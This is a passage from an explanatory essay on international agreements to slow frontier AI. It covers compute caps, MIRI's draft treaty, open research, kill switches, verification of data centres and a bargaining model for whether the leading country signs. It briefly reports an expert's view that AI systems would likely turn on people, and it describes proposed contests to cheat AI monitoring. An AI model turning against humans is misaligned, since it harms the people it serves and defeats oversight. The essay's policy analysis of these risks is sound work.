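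The drawback is that everybody gets less AI, including hospitals and businesses that do no AI research. IFP criticises a proposed ban on AI data centres for this reason. Plan A would apply a much looser cap. Countries would trade permits for a limited amount of compute, which would stop their economies from more than doubling in a year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Compute could still grow fast enough under that cap to shorten the breakout time considerably.

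The hardest question is how to divide the total. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China. China would probably reject a freeze that made this gap permanent, and the United States would be reluctant to let China close it. A cap also would not stop algorithms from improving, and the country with more chips could run more AI systems to do that research.

#### Limiting research on algorithms

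*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would look for such research by interviewing scientists and encouraging whistleblowers.

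Without the ban on research, limits on training would do little against a hidden site. A site with 500,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10^24 calculations in less than an hour and a half, assuming typical efficiency. If nobody discovered better algorithms, though, those chips would not become more dangerous, even over ten years.

The draft would limit training to about a quarter of the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They also see some risk that it would help authoritarian governments, though a smaller one than if development continued as it is now.

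The main objection to the ban is that governments would be trying to control ideas. They would have to decide which mathematics to forbid, and much of the research needs only a small computer. The ban would also become harder to enforce the longer governments waited to adopt it. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them at once, but warned that later advances could make them less effective.

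#### Stopping before AI does the research

A pause that begins when AI can already do the coding leaves both countries close to takeoff. If the pause began earlier, a violator would have to do a long stretch of ordinary research before getting that close.

Suppose the best permitted models are two years of ordinary research away from automating AI research, and a takeoff would then produce a decisive lead in six months. A violator that kept all its people and chips would need 30 months to gain that lead. If its rival needed four months to respond, the rival would have 26 months to detect the violation. If the pause had begun just before takeoff, it would have only two months. Periodic inspections might be enough when there are 26 months to detect a violation, so pausing early could replace a lot of monitoring technology.

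Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before AI can automate AI research. One drawback is that safety researchers would lose the help of more capable AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably want what people want. He thinks a huge number of honest, human-level AI researchers might manage it in a few years. Anyone who agrees with him has a reason to prefer a later pause, even though it is harder to police.

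It may also soon be too late for an early stop. IFP cites leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic who expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028. If they are right, most or all of the example's two-year margin will be gone before negotiators could finish even the modest understandings that Asia Society expects to take one to two years. The evidence is mixed, though, and as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities.

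#### Publishing the research

Plan A would make companies open their research to everyone. A METR researcher explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that outsiders could see the same training code and designs as a company's own scientists and run the same experiments. Customers' data would stay private, and nobody would have direct access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

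Open research makes it harder for a company to build up a private stock of discoveries, so a violator would start without a lead in algorithms. It would also make compliance much easier to check, because experts at rival companies would know what to look for and be eager to report violations.

The METR researcher compares this with her organisation's *Frontier Risk Report*, which relied on information from the companies. METR staff had to show why each question was relevant before asking it, and lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers. For months only a small group at METR could discuss what the companies had said, so they had little chance of finding a danger they hadn't already thought of.

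AI companies would lose very valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead, which could shorten China's breakout time.

Friedman, a METR researcher, thinks this makes the plan politically unworkable in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The agreement would attract Beijing by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system, in which outside auditors inspect the companies.

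#### Building data centres where the rival can destroy them

Plan A tries to undo the growth in compute if the agreement breaks down. Each country could hold a kill switch for the data centres its rival had built since signing. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in countries where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

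In Gan's main example, destroying the chips that a follower had added since the pause began would return its catch-up time to about 12 months. The rival could also do this within hours, whereas restarting its own AI development would take months.

But a state that can destroy its rival's data centres after a breach can also do so during an unrelated crisis. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 because AI does most of the work. A Chinese kill switch could then stop much of the American economy, and a false alarm would do far more damage than a mistaken restart. A government might be too afraid of that to use the switch, and a violator might count on this.

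A reversible switch would be safer. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence. If the rival had to approve the licences, it could halt the chips during a dispute and let them restart afterwards. A mistake would then do less harm, but the rival might also be quicker to use the switch for political pressure.

Destroying the new data centres wouldn't fully restore the situation before the agreement. The United States would regain its old advantage in chips, but China would keep everything it had learned from published American research, and the hidden chips would survive.

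### What can governments build, and when?

In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* compared what governments could verify then with what they might be able to verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Work together on a shared AI project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the giver accepts the danger of misuse | The same |
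| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A US–China pause would depend mainly on regulating data centres. Five years of work starting in July 2025 would have made this possible by mid-2030, but the work has hardly begun. IFP found in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology needed, even by an optimistic count. If serious work began in 2027 and took five years, it would finish in 2032, more than three years after Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research.

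*Introducing Plan A* is more optimistic and estimates that the technology to monitor licensed sites would take one or two years. The Oxford report addresses a harder problem, because it assumes that companies can spread training across many small data centres with little loss, and that an agreement may have to cover computers that armies and intelligence agencies use. Governments might set up a cruder system for large civilian data centres much sooner.

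IFP wants the US government and AI companies to form a consortium to speed this up. The consortium would give researchers access to real hardware, which few of them can afford. One rack of the latest servers can cost more than $3 million, and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also build a pilot data centre in which every component could be verified, and American intelligence agencies would try to cheat the verification.

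IFP also proposes a contest in which each team would run its own small cluster and make practice agreements with the others. A team could win a prize by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. This is probably the most useful of the proposals, because a device that works well in a cooperative laboratory may fail against an operator who owns the building and has months to study it. The contest could expose such failures before two governments relied on the device.

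Chips that enforce rules would take longest. Both countries would first have to trust the design, and then factories would have to make enough of the new chips to outnumber the old ones. If the world's compute doubled every year and every new chip had a guarantee processor, old chips would still provide an eighth of the compute after three years. If the total were then 200 million H100-equivalents, the old chips would account for 25 million, or 50 times as many as the hidden project has in Plan A. Aarne and Petrie suggest registering the old chips and recalling some to add the processor, but governments would still have to inspect the rest in the usual way.

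IFP warns that until better technology exists, an agreement meant to slow the most dangerous research could turn into a pause on all frontier development. A complete stop is easier to check, because inspectors don't have to decide which research is dangerous.

### How inspections expose secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have required inspections. Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about other details, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

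Daley begins his article with this dispute because no scientist could have said whether three or seven inspections was the right number. More inspections would have given Washington more confidence, but also more chances to spy.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying may also show it where to attack if the two later go to war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies the inspecting state without endangering the inspected one, and often no such level exists. The problem is worst when satellites can't show whether the rival is complying and inspectors have to enter buildings where people also do secret but permitted work.

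Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have no other use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley puts AI data centres somewhere in between, because they are easy to see but may do commercial, scientific and intelligence work on the same chips. An inspector who checked a training run might also learn how fast the host country could mobilise its computers in a crisis, which sites did military work and how its best company trained its models.

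#### Why better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology could make this problem worse, though one might expect it to solve the problem by letting inspectors learn more from less data.

Suppose China agrees to give the United States daily power readings from its data centres, believing they reveal only how hard the chips are working. American analysts then develop an AI system that can combine the readings with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when China will finish its next model. China can't take back the readings it has handed over, so it offers only monthly averages from then on. The United States is now less sure China is complying and asks to send inspectors. China refuses because it fears the inspectors would learn even more.

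China might foresee all this and refuse to share any readings. It would have to consider what future AI systems, as well as present ones, could learn from the data.

Domestic politics can make the dispute worse. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which shows that politicians decide how much doubt is acceptable. During the debate over a nuclear test ban, critics pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless.

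Daley explains how better monitoring could narrow the room for agreement, but he has no example of this happening with AI. Better monitoring has also widened that room. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that new ways of verifying missiles late in the Cold War gave negotiators more options and eventually helped make the INF Treaty possible. A new method is more likely to help if inspectors learn much more about compliance from it and little more about anything else.

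#### Checks that reveal less

Engineers are trying to develop methods of this kind. The Oxford report proposes a data centre that both countries have checked and trust. China could send encrypted records of its AI work there, and the computers would examine them and report only whether the work had followed the rules, so American officials would never see the records. IFP describes a similar idea in which an AI system inspects the secret material, gives a short answer and then has its memory wiped.

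Short answers limit what can leak, because a yes or no carries at most one bit of information. If inspectors asked one question a day about each of 1,000 data centres, the answers would add up to at most 46 kilobytes in a year, about as much as a short story. Nobody could steal a model that way, since a frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more. The answers could still reveal something about a country's activities, especially if the inspectors chose their questions cleverly.

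Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks. It remains unclear whether these methods would protect a whole national system against a foreign intelligence agency.

Both sides would also have to trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each country could make its own guarantee processor and that every chip could carry both. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither country could profit from a secret flaw in its own processor. The extra parts might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5 percent of the chip's cost to 10 percent, which would be a small expense in an arms race.

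These methods work best at declared sites. If the United States suspected that a Chinese military base contained a hidden data centre, no encrypted record could show whether it did, and somebody would have to look inside. Private checks could reduce the number of inspections by resolving most doubts about declared sites, but the remaining inspections would be at the most sensitive places.

### Why would the leader sign?

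Monitoring can't help if one side prefers to race. Daley thinks an agreement to give each other warning makes sense when neither country expects a small lead to last. If a country expects its lead to become decisive, it has no reason to help its rival see what is coming.

The usual reply is that the leader could also die in the race. Aarne and Petrie turn this into a simple calculation. They set the value of an agreement at 1. Let U be the value of winning the race, p the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both countries, and w the leader's chance of winning if it doesn't. Losing is worth nothing, so the leader should sign if

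U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe has to be before signing is better than racing.

| Value of winning | Leader has a 50% chance | Leader has an 80% chance | Leader has a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the agreement | Any risk | 17% | 30% |
| 2 times | Any risk | 38% | 47% |
| 5 times | 60% | 75% | 79% |

If the risk is high enough, even a leader certain to beat its rival should sign. Aarne and Petrie put the threshold at 1/U, where U is the value of winning relative to the value of the agreement, but their formula gives 1 − 1/U. The two are equal only if U is 2.

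They think it reasonable to assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the risk is at least 10 percent. A country should then sign unless its chance of winning is above 74 percent. But a leading country with an 80 percent chance would refuse at a 10 percent risk, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much as the agreement. The calculation also treats defeat as no better than extinction. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the same country would sign only if it believed the risk was at least 23 percent, instead of 17 percent.

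The reply to Daley therefore depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. That would not persuade a leader who has a 95 percent chance of winning and values winning twice as much as the agreement. But Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under present conditions, and if he is right, even this leader should sign.

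According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo gives two reasons why AI differs from nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident and destroy their owner, whereas nobody can yet control AI reliably. A president also couldn't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home, but might be able to with superintelligence. Many Americans might therefore want an agreement even if they were sure the United States would beat China.

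American leaders may believe that a long lead would make the race safer. IFP estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead of China and that stricter export controls and other measures might extend this to more than two years. Companies could then spend more time on safety without falling behind. IFP also thinks a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations. But a longer lead would also give the United States less reason to sign. In the table's first row, raising the chance of winning from 80 to 95 percent raises the necessary risk from 17 to 30 percent, unless the leader uses its extra time to make the race much safer.

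China could offer concessions. With the numbers that make the United States refuse an equal agreement, racing is worth 1.08 to the United States and only 0.27 to China, so there is plenty of room for an unequal deal that both prefer to a race. If China transferred 0.08 to the United States, the agreement would be worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.92 to China. But China would then have more reason to cheat, so monitoring would have to keep China's chance of winning after a secret breakout below 68 percent, compared with 74 percent under an equal agreement.

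The leader could instead promise not to develop anything that would let it destroy its rival's nuclear forces, while continuing to improve its AI. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to prefer this kind of promise and followers to distrust it. Nobody can list in advance every technology that might threaten nuclear forces, and by the time a new one appeared, the follower might be too weak to object. The follower would do better to demand limits on AI itself while it still had the power to bargain.

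Daley's argument favours an early agreement, because the leading country has less reason to refuse while it is unsure it would win. But an early agreement would have to rely on the least mature verification technology. Governments that signed one in the next year or two would depend mostly on inspectors and intelligence agencies, so they would have to stop far enough short of takeoff to leave many months for a response.
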